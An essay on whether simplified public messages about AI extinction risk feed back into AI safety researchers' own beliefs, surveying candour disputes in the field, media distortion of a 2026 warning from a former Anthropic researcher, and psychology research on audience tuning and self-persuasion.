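# How simplified public messages about AI risk feed back into AI safety researchers' own beliefs

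## What the worry is and what would count as evidence for it

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealingly simple but argue that it does not fit how the field's researchers and organisations talk. Much of the field began with a narrower concern, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about that risk, to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the concern into five problems an engineer could work on. *Mind the Gap!* also describes the strong influence of effective altruism,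 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

People who work on AI safety have quite different employers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems, employ safety researchers. Non-profits such as METR test those systems for dangerous abilities. University labs and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do research, while campaign groups such as PauseAI organise protests and press for a halt to the most advanced development. The field is small, and only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide handle its funding applications. According to an estimate from September 2025, it had about 600 full-time posts in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 400 in total three years earlier. These figures are probably low, since they leave out academics who do similar work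 without calling it AI safety.

Campaigners and researchers overlap, but they do not always agree about tactics. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls founding PauseAI's US branch and hearing from safety experts in Berkeley that existential risk was too "weird" for a mass movement. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a technical community that warned of the risks before it had built a broad coalition.

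Researchers nonetheless address the public directly, and politicians respond to them. In September 2026, a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, went viral, and two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account on X. Fortune (2026) reports that within roughly 48 hours, US Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

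*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) explains this kind of access by describing AI experts as an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. These experts can reach top decision-makers in companies and politics. Policy organisations also look for people who understand the technical side and can explain it, so a researcher easily becomes an advocate. Sometimes a whole organisation makes this change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent two decades on theoretical research and since 2024 has turned to advocacy.

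The field also uses the same channels to talk to outsiders and to its own members. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student deciding on a career may read the same forum post as a senior researcher. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, notes in its announcement of a talk by Ahmed that members work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the global debate. Yet the community is also inward-looking. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.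 *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study for the point that the community's members rely heavily on trust and reputation. So little separates what the field tells outsiders from what its members read.

### The worry

David Manheim, a policy researcher who has taken part in effective altruism's discussions of AI for years, put the worry this way in 2026: "Movements distort their own public positions and then lose track of the distortion." In Manheim's account, someone holds a view outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable, and says something weaker, meaning to say the real thing later. Newcomers then learn the weaker version, and the original survives only in private conversation. Manheim admits to having blurred "global catastrophe" and extinction in this way. But Manheim also thinks that the years of careful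 talk mostly did help the field's credibility, and that effective altruists never agreed on how large the danger was. This disagreement complicates the story, because it means there was no single private view for the public message to depart from.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had raised a related concern in 2022, in response to a proposal that more people should leave technical research and try to "buy time", partly by persuading others of the danger. Habryka answered that young people especially should not spend their first years in the field convincing others, and called this "a terrible epistemic environment in which to engage honestly with the ideas". Habryka argued that political work tempts people to exaggerate and confuses both the public and researchers about the field's concepts. One of Habryka's examples was outreach to machine-learning researchers. People had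 distorted the arguments about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) to fit the format of machine-learning papers, and many readers came away confused about what makes an AI system safe. Habryka called all this a quick rant, and considered some ways of buying time among the best things to do with one's career. A defender of the proposal replied that the field cannot leave policy alone because much of the outcome depends on non-technical forces.

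In Manheim's account, older members may keep their original view while the next generation inherits a diluted one, whereas Habryka fears damage to the persuader's own thinking.

Critch and Krueger (2020) raised a related concern earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which lists "discourse impairment" among the social conditions that could make AI more dangerous. They argue that the quality of discussion may fall if the subject becomes politicised, and they cite work on climate science suggesting that researchers understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist and that such pressures can affect which problems they study. They add that individuals lose a chance to improve their own judgement when colleagues do not speak openly. Their concern is mostly about researchers not speaking openly, though their point about the choice of problems is close to Manheim's.

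A commenter under *Mottes and baileys in AI discourse* fears the opposite error. The commenter thinks MIRI became unreasonably confident about how hard AI safety is because it kept responding to bad critics and never built the best case for optimism itself. For the same reason, the commenter thinks creating a public movement around AI safety is a mistake.

These complaints concern four different practices. Shortening means leaving out detail to save space. For example, "engineers grow AI systems, they don't craft them" is far briefer than an account of how training works, and about as true. Selective emphasis means saying only true things but choosing which ones to say, as when someone who fears extinction talks to a sceptical audience mainly about the harm that recommender systems do. Understatement means making a weaker claim than the speaker believes. Overstatement means making a stronger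 one, such as saying "will" when the speaker thinks "might", or giving a date earlier than the speaker's own timeline (the estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability).

Only some of this simplification is strategic, meaning that speakers leave out, soften or sharpen parts of their real view because of the effect on an audience. The boundary is blurry, since being understood is also an effect on an audience. How candid researchers ought to be is a separate dispute. Each kind of strategic simplification would affect researchers differently. If understatement fed back into the beliefs of the researchers who practise it, they should become calmer than the evidence warrants, and overstatement should make them more alarmed. Selective emphasis would probably affect their choice of research topics more than their estimates of the danger. If speakers seldom mentioned a threat model (a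 worked-out account of how a harm would come about) in public, fewer researchers would work on it. A general charge that messaging has distorted the field is therefore hard to test until somebody says in which direction.

### What counts as feedback

Feedback, in the strict sense, occurs when a field's public message changes its own researchers' beliefs or priorities in a way that new evidence about AI does not explain. This means that a researcher with the same evidence would have had different beliefs or priorities if the field's message had been different. Priorities can change even when beliefs do not. For example, a researcher may keep the same estimate of each danger but change topic because grants now favour another one.

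A shift in opinion among the public or legislators does not count as feedback here, and neither does a gap between what researchers say and what they believe. If that gap lasts for years, it is evidence against feedback in those researchers, because they have repeated the public version without coming to believe it. Manheim's older colleagues, who still express the original view in private, would be an example.

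Talking to outsiders can also improve a researcher's views. If a researcher drops an argument because a question from a legislator's aide exposed a hole in it, that is a good reason, and it makes sense to treat it like new evidence.

Statements by colleagues are harder to classify. When a respected researcher says publicly that the danger is high, a listener has some reason to raise their own estimate, provided the researcher really believes it. If the researcher has adjusted the statement for the audience, the adjustment also affects the listener's estimate, and that part of the change is feedback, though neither person may ever know how large it was.

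### Other explanations for the same facts

Suppose a group of researchers repeats a claim in public for five years, and at the end most of them believe it. Feedback may have caused this, or the researchers may have sincerely changed their minds first and adjusted the message afterwards. Dated private writing could establish whether their beliefs or their message changed first.

New evidence may also have changed both the message and researchers' beliefs. This is especially hard to rule out for AI because the systems have changed so quickly. Elmore writes that the Berkeley experts once thought a pause in AI development was almost impossible, and that barely three years later Americans rank the danger from AI above abortion or guns. If those experts now speak more favorably of a pause, the campaign's message may have influenced them, but so may three years of AI progress and changing polls.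 Manheim criticizes strategic messaging but attributes the sudden rise in public interest to the technology, not to anyone's framing.

The remaining rival explanation is selection, meaning that people who already believed the message joined the field and nobody changed their mind. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews critics who say that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (a view that gives great moral weight to the far future) have fostered ideological homogeneity. From outside, a field whose members arrived like-minded would look much like one whose message had persuaded them. If the field did grow from 400 posts to 1,100 in three years, well over half of the posts in 2025 were new, so the average opinion could have moved a long way without any individual changing their mind. Where the public message itself drew the new people in, it may well have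 shifted the field's priorities, but that would not show that anyone's beliefs had changed.

A belief can also be both convenient and correct. One forum commenter suspects that people at MIRI rank a halt to AI development above longer-term questions because they have been closest to a public debate that avoids those questions. The commenter admits that the case for a halt may be right, and sees no equally good independent viewpoint from which to check.

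A copied omission would be strong evidence that simplified public messages feed back into researchers' beliefs. Suppose an argument holds only if companies release a system without testing it, and the public version leaves this condition out. If researchers' later internal papers also leave it out, although nobody has shown that the condition is unnecessary, the public message is a much likelier source of the gap than any discovery about AI. Comparing researchers who do public advocacy with colleagues who saw the same results but stayed out of it gives weaker evidence, since the two groups may have differed from the start. Randomly assigning people to argue a side removes that problem but makes the setting more artificial. Anonymous surveys let researchers answer without an audience, but a single round cannot show change, and two rounds can show a change of mind only if the same people answer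 both.

### Five possible routes

A public message needs some path back to the researchers' own beliefs or priorities. Five are plausible, and several could operate at once:

- Self-persuasion: a researcher argues for a position in public and comes to believe it.
- Deference to respected colleagues: researchers treat a prominent person's public statement as that person's full view and give it weight in place of their own analysis.
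- Press coverage: a claim loses its caveats on the way through the media, and researchers then take up the version without them.
- Recruitment and funding: the message influences who joins the field and which projects funders support.
- Public commitments: a person or organisation that has argued for a position in public finds it costly to abandon, and goes on defending it or planning around it.

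## How researchers' views are simplified for the public and for governments

All five routes begin with what researchers tell the public, so it matters how much this differs from what they think. People who fear extinction often talk about milder, nearer risks instead. When others repeat a warning that contains an "if", a "could" or a percentage, they may make it stronger.

### Milder than the belief

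In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI president Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had apparently misjudged the official while audience tuning, which means shaping what one says to fit what one thinks the listener believes. This is one anecdote from someone who campaigns for bluntness, and Soares also reports the objection that officials in such stories may only be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

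In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares lists sentences that seem too soft when the speaker privately fears much worse. In one, the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but says only that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. In another, the speaker thinks the danger is substantial but says that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. Someone with milder fears could say either sentence candidly, so this kind of understatement is hard for listeners to detect.

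The "very small chance" argument has also reached people who reject it. A commenter who reads Substack discussions of effective altruism says many readers there believe the movement wants people to care about AI because of a low probability of a terrible outcome, and resent this as a rhetorical trick. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is really small. Other commenters corrected him, pointing to informed sceptics who put it at around 1%.

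Policy workers describe the same temptation. One wrote on LessWrong that they often wanted to mention existential risk only briefly, then move on to points that were true and easy for the listener to accept. These were typically about misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries, or AI's usefulness for biological and cyber weapons in the next few years.

Soares thinks such caution also weakened SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly more diluted bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson from how national politicians talked about AI regulation. Ted Cruz, who would react with alarm to Coxon's warning in 2026, was then arguing that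 regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would entrench the biggest companies. Soares thinks they did not see extinction as the issue, and that a bill requiring annual reports gave them little reason to. Soares concedes that the episode fits both theories.

### The extinction statement and the book title

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the field's best-known public message, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

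The sentence contains no probability, date, threat model or policy. The Center said in a preface that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The heads of those three companies had not signed it.

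The Center named extinction outright but strategically left out the points on which its signatories would have disagreed. Someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 90% could both honestly sign the sentence. Readers therefore cannot infer any signatory's own views from it, and a newcomer who takes the list of names as agreement on a particular account of the danger is mistaken.

Soares and Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and in the book they limit the claim to superintelligence built with something like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. The title is too short to include this condition, which matters because it leaves open that a later generation with better science could build superintelligence and live.

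Soares and Yudkowsky believe roughly what their book's title says, so for them it is a short version of their view. Many of their colleagues would overstate their own views if they repeated the title because it is memorable. For example, one commenter on Soares's essay strongly agreed that people should talk about their concerns without embarrassment, but did not believe the title. The commenter instead said that "there is a real threat model for existential risk" and that society should do more about it.

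### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 is easier to trace because many outlets rewrote it within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Here Coxon was reporting what other people believe, and gave a date but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added a personal estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years.

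The word "could" mostly survived in the headlines. The rest of the message did less well:

- **The date.** Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed to Coxon a year that seems to come from Hubinger's estimate. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, changed the period inside the quotation marks, although the article below quotes Coxon correctly.
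- **The odds.** Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joined Hubinger's percentage to Coxon's date and produced a forecast that neither of them had made. Chen's summary under the headline attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the right period. The "could" has gone from this headline too.
- **The speaker.** The editorial staff behind The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) kept both "could" and the date, but presented the warning as Coxon's own prediction. Newport went further and gave a commentary a title in which Anthropic had "threatened to kill billions of people".

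Media coverage can also drop the uncertainty even when the headline includes a hedge. TMZ used "could" in the title of *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), but in the blurb it promised to tell readers "just how much time we have left".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also dropped Hubinger's smaller qualifications. Hubinger had written that Anthropic does "not yet" have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. The article described the company as having no plan and not being on a path to finding one.

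Some journalists weakened the warning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase is as true of a one-in-a-million chance as it is of an estimate above 10%.

These headlines are not a systematic sample, so they do not show how common each change was. Two weeks after the post, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worried in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that repetition would turn Coxon's conditional wording into a fixed date. The essay argues that setting a date for extinction requires more than a date for dangerous capabilities. Somebody must also show that people will deploy those capabilities, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will then kill everyone. A rising benchmark such as METR's graph of task lengths shows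 none of these things. The headlines above complicate Davila Montenegro's worry, because their sense of a deadline came less from a missing "could" than from the date beside it, and Coxon's own wording had included a date.

Coxon also wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", which answers an older charge. According to Axios, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon replied that leaving two months before any equity vested had removed any reason to inflate Anthropic's value. That is a good answer for Coxon, but it does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there. Still, saying publicly that a company has no plan for controlling what it intends to build would be a strange way to promote it, and Yudkowsky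 and Bostrom were warning of extinction long before either company existed. The charge also implies that insiders say more in public than they believe, whereas Coxon described many executives and senior researchers who "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private.

### The dispute over candour, 2023 to 2025

People in the field had been arguing about that kind of phrasing for three years. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which describes a line of reasoning they said they had met far too often. People who reason this way think it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do. But they also think a halt is not feasible, and that anyone who asks for one loses credibility on the measures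 that are. So they ask only for those measures and are tactical about the rest, without stating outright falsehoods.

Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because people who hide their beliefs this way can predict that others will believe something false. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or hold back as its models reach set levels of danger. They said many safety researchers praised these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop altogether. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Gabe that theirs was a minority view. They also answered the usual excuse about the Overton window by saying that those who feel stuck in it "ARE the Overton window".

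The most popular objection in the comments was to the word "lying". The commenter argued that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. This seems right about the policy request, but it does not answer the complaint about researchers who never mention the stronger policy they would prefer.

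Others pointed out that Conjecture's own allies simplified too. ControlAI, a campaign group launched by people from Conjecture, displayed a banner on X in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared to say that "there's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction". Amodei had actually put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10% and 25%. The banner used the top of his range and changed catastrophe to extinction. Another critic worried that if campaigners use such statements against the people who make them, other company heads will say less. Several people replied that the heads of AI companies owe the public an honest answer regardless.

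Habryka and Olivia Jimenez discussed the essay in a public dialogue the following month. Much of it concerned people in Washington who keep quiet about their fear of extinction or their links to effective altruism. One example was an adviser who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China might misuse it or it might get out of control, and that policy should balance innovation with safety. In the dialogue, this does not count as lying, but it can mislead because everything the adviser says may be true without showing how dire the adviser thinks the situation is. Habryka was more worried about concealed affiliations. If officials discovered that a close-knit group with a shared ideology had quietly gained influence over them, Habryka expected them to be furious and their trust to be very hard to regain.

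A participant in ControlAI's campaign commented that in Washington they had fairly often seen people withhold information strategically, deliberately choose misleading frames or say what they thought the listener wanted to hear. The participant found the San Francisco Bay Area more honest, but said people there kept quiet for fear of saying something imprecise and looking stupid.

MIRI then made bluntness its official policy. Gretta Duleba wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that the institute aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba argued that legislators' usual compromises would weaken any safety law until it was useless, and that they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone.

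The book endorsements that Soares reported in his 2025 essay added some evidence that bluntness can work. Of seven national security professionals whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were changing their view of what Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 does not show that the same approach would have worked in 2023.

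### The exchanges of 2026

In February 2026 Alfour, now writing for ControlAI, argued that many policy organisations were worrying about respectability when the main problem was that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. ControlAI had been telling British politicians about both directly, and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Someone who briefs European policymakers has described a similar lack of awareness. This person's rough estimate is that 2% of the officials they deal with know enough to have a view, another 10% have mostly heard dismissals, and the rest have never discussed the subject. If that is typical, the choice between blunt and careful wording matters less to governments than supporters of either approach suppose.

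The sharpest exchange came in April 2026, when Rob Bensinger, who had long worked on MIRI's communications, wrote on X that effective altruists tend to be "extremely strategic and game-playing" about how they spin what they say. Bensinger singled out Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning those around Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder. Bensinger attributed to them, among other views, the belief that people worried about AI should coordinate to play down their concerns so as not to look like alarmists.

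The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue, and cited public statements. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had published a 50% estimate of doom and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander granted that Open Philanthropy words its public statements carefully. But he argued that these people do not believe every strategy except a pause is hopeless, and that this is why they had never said so.

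Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, knows many of the people concerned and thought both posts inaccurate. Shlegeris considered Amodei and Open Philanthropy's staff reasonably honest about the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Shlegeris believes that Amodei sincerely puts that risk below 5%, which Shlegeris thinks is far too low, and that most of those who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy put it higher. Shlegeris added that some effective altruists equivocate or are shy about their beliefs, but that group does so less than many others.

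Bensinger then apologised for seeming to criticise all past and present Open Philanthropy staff, and called the description of the "cluster" needlessly confusing and sloppy. Bensinger still thought the broader criticism of effective altruism's culture was largely correct, but was unsure how to divide the responsibility, some of which might belong to MIRI itself. Alexander also withdrew a claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

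Another participant still defended part of the charge, saying that Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, had expressed similar views about messaging some years earlier. A sceptic searched Cotra's writings with ChatGPT and found caveats, such as a request not to share a draft forecast widely "in a low bandwidth way", but nothing that amounted to a plan to play down the danger. The participant remembered a strong impression from the time but was only about 75% sure that written evidence existed.

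For prominent people who have published their estimates, then, the gap between private and public views looks small. Much of what Bensinger took for spin was sincere disagreement about how likely disaster is. An outsider could easily make the same mistake with Amodei's numbers. A 25% chance that things go very badly is compatible with a chance below 5% of catastrophic misalignment, because the larger figure may include other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, a risk Alexander thinks Amodei takes seriously. Someone who takes 25% to be Amodei's estimate of extinction, a reading encouraged by ControlAI's banner, will hear Amodei's calmer remarks as evasion.

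The gap is probably wider among policy staff who speak to officials and seldom publish their own estimates, since the accounts of Soares, the ControlAI campaigner and the policy workers themselves agree. Accounts conflict about senior staff at AI companies. In April, Shlegeris found Amodei honest about misalignment. Five months later, Coxon reported hearing many executives and senior researchers express fear in private, though they sounded calmer in the press. Coxon named nobody, so both may be right about different people. The fears Coxon described may also have grown as the models improved. All of this evidence rests on what a few well-connected people say they have heard.

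## Self-persuasion: coming to believe what one argues

A policy worker may spend years talking to officials about AI and bioterrorism while privately worrying most that AI systems will escape human control. Over time, this person may come to believe that bioterrorism is the bigger problem. This would be an example of self-persuasion, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. In their best experiments, they randomly assign people a side to argue. This rules out earlier beliefs as the reason the two sides disagree afterwards, which anecdotes from Washington can't do.

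To prepare for a briefing, the policy worker searches memory for facts and arguments that support the message, and so thinks of more points on that side than on the other. The worker then rehearses those points and says them aloud. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) explains that people more easily recall what they have put into words, used recently or produced themselves, so these points become easier to remember than the ones left out. When a colleague asks a month later how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is, the worker may therefore draw on the briefing more than on the papers behind it. The worker may also want to seem consistent. Telling an official one thing and believing another is uncomfortable, and changing the belief is one way to end the discomfort.

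Of the explanations for self-persuasion, only the wish for consistency involves a motive. The others could apply to an honest person who forgot to allow for how one-sided their search for arguments had been.

### Remembering the version one told

Higgins and Rholes (1978) ran the classic experiment on audience tuning. They gave people a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be read as good or bad, and asked them to write a description from which a listener could identify him. They also mentioned that the listener either liked or disliked the man. People wrote kinder descriptions for a listener who liked him. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even if they made their first attempt two weeks afterwards. People who expected to write a description but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the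 listener's opinion was apparently not enough to bias memory.

Echterhoff and colleagues then tested when this happens in three experiments with 258 students at the University of Cologne, who described a student called Michael to a listener called Armin. In the first experiment, the students learned ten minutes after writing whether Armin had recognised Michael from their description. Among students told that he had, those who had written for an Armin who liked Michael remembered Michael more favourably than those who had written for an Armin who disliked him. The gap was 1.23 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Among students told that Armin had failed, there was no such gap, although they had slanted their descriptions just as much.

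In the second experiment, Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser. The students slanted their descriptions for both, but their memories shifted clearly only after they had written for the fellow student. Their trust in Armin's judgement of other people seemed to explain part of this difference. The third experiment combined the designs of the first two and suggested that trust mattered more than group membership. Students who heard that the trainee hairdresser had recognised Michael showed a weaker bias that just missed statistical significance. The correlation between the slant of the description and the slant of the memory was 0.44 among students who trusted Armin most and 0.01 among those who trusted him least.

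Later work complicates both findings. Pinelli (2022) cites the view that speakers' memories can shift even if they produce no message, as long as they regard the listener as a good enough authority. Outsiders can also have this authority. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* that Germans' memories shifted after they addressed three Turkish listeners who all held the same opinion. A listener's expertise seems to have a similar effect.

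These experiments used small groups, mostly of about 16 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The participants also knew nothing about Michael except what they had just read, whereas someone who has studied AI for ten years has much more knowledge to draw on.

### Debaters who argue a side they did not choose

The best test outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Most were students, and on average they had debated for more than two years. In each round the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it. One motion was that states should aggressively fund geoengineering instead of trying to mitigate climate change. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare,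 without looking anything up. They filled in one survey just before they spoke and another after the hour-long debate.

Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. They also asked how likely it was that teams on the same side would win in the other rooms, which measures confidence in the case separately from the debaters' confidence in their own skill. Finally, they let the debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

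Before the tournament began, the two sides' factual beliefs were identical on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Confidence differed by 6 points. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The charity donations showed no clear effect at that stage. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects were larger because journals prefer to publish large effects and laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easy to sway.

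After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the two sides' factual beliefs still differed by 5 points. The gap had been 7 points before the debate, and the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in confidence went from 7 points to 8 at the online tournaments, the only ones where debaters were asked about confidence again. A small effect on donations also appeared after the debate. Debaters still leaned towards their own side even though the number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The study could have missed a modest narrowing, though, because it was only large enough to have a good chance of detecting one that halved the gap.

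Disagreement between left-wing and right-wing debaters did shrink during the same hour. Schwardmann and colleagues think this is because many people were arguing against their own politics, so the debate did not reinforce the political divide. If so, the assigned positions lasted because the debaters kept arguing for them.

A larger prize made little difference either. The debaters could win a prize for accurate answers, and online it was either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was no smaller with the larger prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. The tenfold increase is a weaker test than it sounds, because of how the chance of winning was calculated. It was 1 − (R − r/100)², where r was the percentage a debater gave and R was 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Giving one's true belief is the best strategy under this rule,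 but being a few points off reduces expected winnings very little. Arguing a side cost the debaters about €2 of expected winnings when the prize was €50, judging by how much better the adjudicators did on the same questions.

Debaters with more experience showed less bias in their factual beliefs but were just as biased in their confidence in their side. The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points for debaters with less than the median experience and about 4 for the rest. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, expected the bias and even overestimated it for factual beliefs, so a community can know about self-persuasion and still be subject to it.

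At the end of the second day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size just after the debates, although everyone had taken part in at least one unrelated debate in between. The researchers could not follow the debaters after that.

Before speaking, debaters had thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, so something else must explain most of that second effect. People may come to believe their case because believing it makes them more convincing. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to fit their assigned side did score slightly higher, but the evidence for this is weak.

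Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found similar evidence in a classroom experiment that randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured that side. It made no difference to remind them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

The effect varied widely by motion, so the 7-point average gap can't be taken as a forecast for arguments about AI. On the motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while on a few others it was close to zero or reversed. The gap is also between two opposing sides, so each side was closer than that to a neutral position. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators' factual beliefs lay between those of the two sides, about 3 points from one and 6 from the other. Holden Karnofsky's published 50% estimate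 of doom and the below-5% estimate of catastrophic misalignment that Buck Shlegeris attributes to Dario Amodei are much further apart than the two sides were.

### What remains of cognitive dissonance

The most famous explanation of self-persuasion is cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to remove the inconsistency. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who were not paid to say this, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid $1 had to reduce their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so bad.

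Later experimenters usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that they could refuse or simply told them to do it. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular policy, which in nearly every laboratory was a rise in their own tuition fees. They believed that a university committee would read what they wrote. The researchers told only half of these students that they could choose whether to write. A third group, who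 could also refuse, wrote about other topics for the committee to look into.

Contrary to the prediction, students who could refuse to write did not support the policy more than students who were simply told to write. On a nine-point scale of support, the first group averaged 2.60 and the second 2.66, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the wrong direction. The sample was large enough to rule out anything but a tiny effect. The instructions had worked, since the first group felt much freer to decline.

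But arguing for the policy still changed attitudes. Students who wrote about other topics averaged 2.14, so those who had argued freely for the fee rise were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable, about the same size as the effect on factual beliefs at the debating tournaments. Most laboratories had also asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier. In those laboratories, support then rose by 1.00 point among students who argued under free choice, 0.97 among those told to argue and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. Arguing therefore explains only about half of the increase in support. Even after the essay, the average student strongly opposed higher fees.

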